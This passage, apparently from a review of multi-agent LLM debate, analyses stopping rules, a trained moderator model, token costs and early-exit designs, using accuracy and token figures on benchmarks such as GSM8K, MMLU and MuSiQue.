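GPT-4.1 is the exception. Stopping at round 3 lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by 4.7 points but saved 31,000 tokens per question. If a right answer is worth 300,000 tokens, the lost accuracy is worth 14,000 tokens per question, which is less than the early stop saved. The 11 extra rounds would be worthwhile only if a right answer were worth more than about 666,000 tokens.

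An adaptive rule also could have helped most here, since it might have stopped most debates early and continued the few that needed it. Wang and colleagues didn't run their stopping rules with GPT-4.1, so nobody knows whether one would have recovered the loss.

### A moderator that learns when to stop

*Meta-Moderator* replaces hand-written stopping rules with a trained model. In its main setting, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B answer independently and then debate for up to five exchanges. After each set of answers, a separately trained copy reads the question and the latest two answers, then either continues the debate or stops it and gives a final answer.

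To train the moderator, its developers recorded debates on 1,000 questions from GSM8K and MMLU and treated each round as a separate example. For each example, the moderator writes eight possible decisions. The reinforcement-learning algorithm scores them and makes those above the group's average more likely. A decision earns reward for:

- following the required format
- stopping when at least one debater has the right answer, or continuing when neither does
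- giving the right final answer

The second reward depends on the current answers, not on what another round would achieve, so the moderator earns this reward by continuing even when neither debater can solve the question. No reward depends on the number of tokens used.

The rewards can also favour stopping when the right answer is probably missing. Suppose each is worth 1 and the moderator can choose only between the debaters' answers. Let p be the chance that at least one debater is right, and c the chance that the moderator then picks the right answer. Leaving out the format reward, which is the same either way, stopping earns p + pc on average and continuing earns 1 − p. Stopping is better when

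p > 1/(2 + c)

If c is 0.8, the moderator should stop once p exceeds 36%.

The table gives accuracy in percent and tokens per question, including the moderator's calls.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step-by-step answer | 83.4 / 336 | 33.6 / 516 | 67.4 / 354 | 62.6 / 485 |
| Debate, then vote | 79.0 / 10,972 | 27.8 / 16,442 | 66.4 / 18,461 | 61.8 / 13,223 |
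| Debate with untrained moderator | 79.8 / 12,330 | 33.8 / 10,061 | 68.8 / 7,009 | 61.6 / 22,351 |
| Debate with trained moderator | 83.8 / 3,522 | 35.8 / 10,669 | 72.0 / 4,192 | 67.2 / 4,018 |

The trained moderator clearly improves on the other debates, but those are weak baselines because a vote between two debaters can only end in agreement or a tie. On GSM8K, the trained system got two more of the 500 questions right than a single answer did, using ten times as many tokens.

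Its gains over a single answer on StrategyQA and MMLU are larger, at 4.6 points each. At the usual value, each gain is worth 13,800 tokens per question, well above the 3,500 to 3,800 extra tokens used. But the same number of tokens would be enough for a vote among 11 step-by-step answers on StrategyQA or eight on MMLU, and the study doesn't include such a vote.

### Stopping and choosing do different jobs

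On GSM8K, as on MATH500, the trained moderator did best when it both stopped the debate and chose the answer, scoring 83.8%. It scored 81.8% when it only chose the answer, after a fixed three rounds. When it only decided when to stop, the score was 79.4% if a vote chose the answer and 80.4% if an untrained judge did.

Ordinary debate scored 79.0% with a vote and 80.0% with a judge. Trained stopping added only 0.4 points in each case, or two questions in 500. Having the trained moderator choose the answer has a larger but inconsistent effect. On StrategyQA, choosing after three fixed rounds scored 62.0%, compared with 66.4% for an ordinary vote and 72.0% for the full system. The moderator may choose better at the point where it would have stopped the debate, before later arguments introduce mistakes.

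Counts of missed answers also suggest that training helped mainly by improving the moderator's choice of answer. On GSM8K, at least one debater had given the right answer by the time the moderator stopped the debate on 432 questions with the untrained moderator and 431 with the trained one. The untrained moderator failed to return that answer 33 times, and the trained one 12 times. On MMLU, training reduced the number of questions on which the right answer appeared from 385 to 351, but cut the misses from 77 to 15. The net gain was 28 questions, because there were 62 fewer misses and the right answer appeared on 34 fewer questions.

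Some of those misses disappear simply because the debate is shorter. If the moderator stops the debate while both debaters agree on the right answer, it has no wrong answer to choose.

Formatting may explain another part of the gain. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a single answer scored 15.4%, ordinary debate with a vote 14.4%, and the trained moderator 29.4%. Yang and colleagues measured the same model at 81.3% with a vote among 16 answers. Such a large gap suggests that the scoring program failed to read many correct solutions, a problem a moderator could fix just by restating the answer.

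*Meta-Moderator* reports that the untrained moderator often used nearly all the available rounds, while the trained one used far fewer. On a rough count, the 3,522 tokens per GSM8K question are enough for the independent answers and little more than one exchange. A useful control would therefore have the trained moderator choose an answer after exactly one exchange. On AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, however, the trained system used more tokens than the untrained one (12,802 per problem, compared with 8,598).

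The token counts exclude training. Generating the training debates took about 11.25 million tokens, and the system would have to answer about 1,500 GSM8K questions to save that many compared with the debate followed by a vote. Reinforcement learning used additional computation, for which the study gives no token count. Compared with a single answer or a shorter debate, the system may not save any tokens to offset its training.

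### When adapting pays

Adaptive control can help most when some questions need several exchanges, others need none, and a program can tell them apart. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are easy. A vote after round 1 gets 57 of them right, and debate changes nothing. On the other 40 questions, accuracy is 40% after round 1, 50% after round 2, 58% after round 3 and 64% after round 4.

A moderator reads the answers after each of the first three rounds, using 1,700 tokens each time. If its signal is accurate, it stops the easy questions after round 1 and lets the hard ones run for four rounds. If its signal is useless, it extends 40 questions at random. The last column shows the value of the right answers, at 300,000 tokens each, minus the tokens used.

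| Design | Right answers | Tokens | Net value compared with two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote after round 1 | 73.0 | 210,000 | −540,000 |
| Two rounds for every question | 77.0 | 870,000 | 0 |
| Four rounds for every question | 82.6 | 2,190,000 | +360,000 |
| Moderator with an accurate signal | 82.6 | 1,308,000 | +1,242,000 |
| Moderator with a useless signal | 76.8 | 1,308,000 | −486,000 |

The moderator beats debates of every fixed length when its signal is accurate, but when the signal is useless, the moderator uses the same number of tokens and does worse than a two-round debate.

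Suppose the first exchange raises the number of right answers from 80 to 82 and later rounds change nothing. A rule that waits until the majority answer has stayed the same across two transitions stops 90 debates after round 3 and the other ten after round 4. It uses 1,596,000 tokens, while a fixed two-round debate gets the same 82 right answers with 870,000. The results with GPT-4o-mini look more like this case.

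### A short debate with an early exit

The second example also allows a simpler kind of adaptation. Suppose all three debaters agree at the start on 80 of the 100 questions. The system can check for unanimity without a model call, return those 80 answers, and run one exchange on the other 20 questions. This uses 342,000 tokens, 528,000 fewer than two rounds for every question. At the usual value, skipping those 80 debates is worthwhile unless they would have added a net gain of more than 1.76 right answers.

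*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* compared a vote among three answers with a seven-call debate on 300 MuSiQue questions. The table shows how many of the vote's wrong answers the debate corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones.

| The three initial answers | Llama 3.1 8B: corrected / spoiled | Ministral 3 8B: corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|
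| All the same | 17 / 18 | 5 / 8 |
| Two the same | 14 / 17 | 8 / 16 |
| All different | 16 / 2 | 14 / 9 |

Debating the unanimous questions would have lowered accuracy slightly with both models. Debating only when all three answers differed gave 45.0% accuracy with Llama, compared with 43.7% for debating every question and 40.3% for always voting. With Ministral it gave 50.7%, compared with 47.0% for debating every question and 49.0% for always voting. These gains over the better fixed method are four and five questions out of 300, and neither is statistically significant. But this rule required debate on only 25% of the questions with Llama and 31% with Ministral.

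Choosing perfectly between voting and debate on each question would have scored 56.0% and 58.0%, so the rule achieved little of the possible gain. With Llama, 31 of the 47 questions that debate corrected had at least two matching initial answers. The paper calls all 31 (66%) unanimous errors, but by its own counts only 17 of the 47 (36%) were unanimous. Initial disagreement is therefore better for identifying questions where debate will do little harm than for finding all those where it would help.

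A confidence-based system can outperform a plain vote that uses about as many tokens. Yoa and colleagues also ran their confidence-based system, LASE, five times per question and took a vote on the results. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH500, this scored 88.0% using 5,400 tokens, solving eight more of the 500 problems than the plain seven-answer vote.

With GPT-4.1-mini, a single run of LASE scored 74.2% on the same problems, compared with 73.8% for both the seven-answer vote and a two-round debate. Its advantage there was almost entirely in token use, with 1,800 tokens per problem against 7,300 for the vote and 16,100 for the debate.
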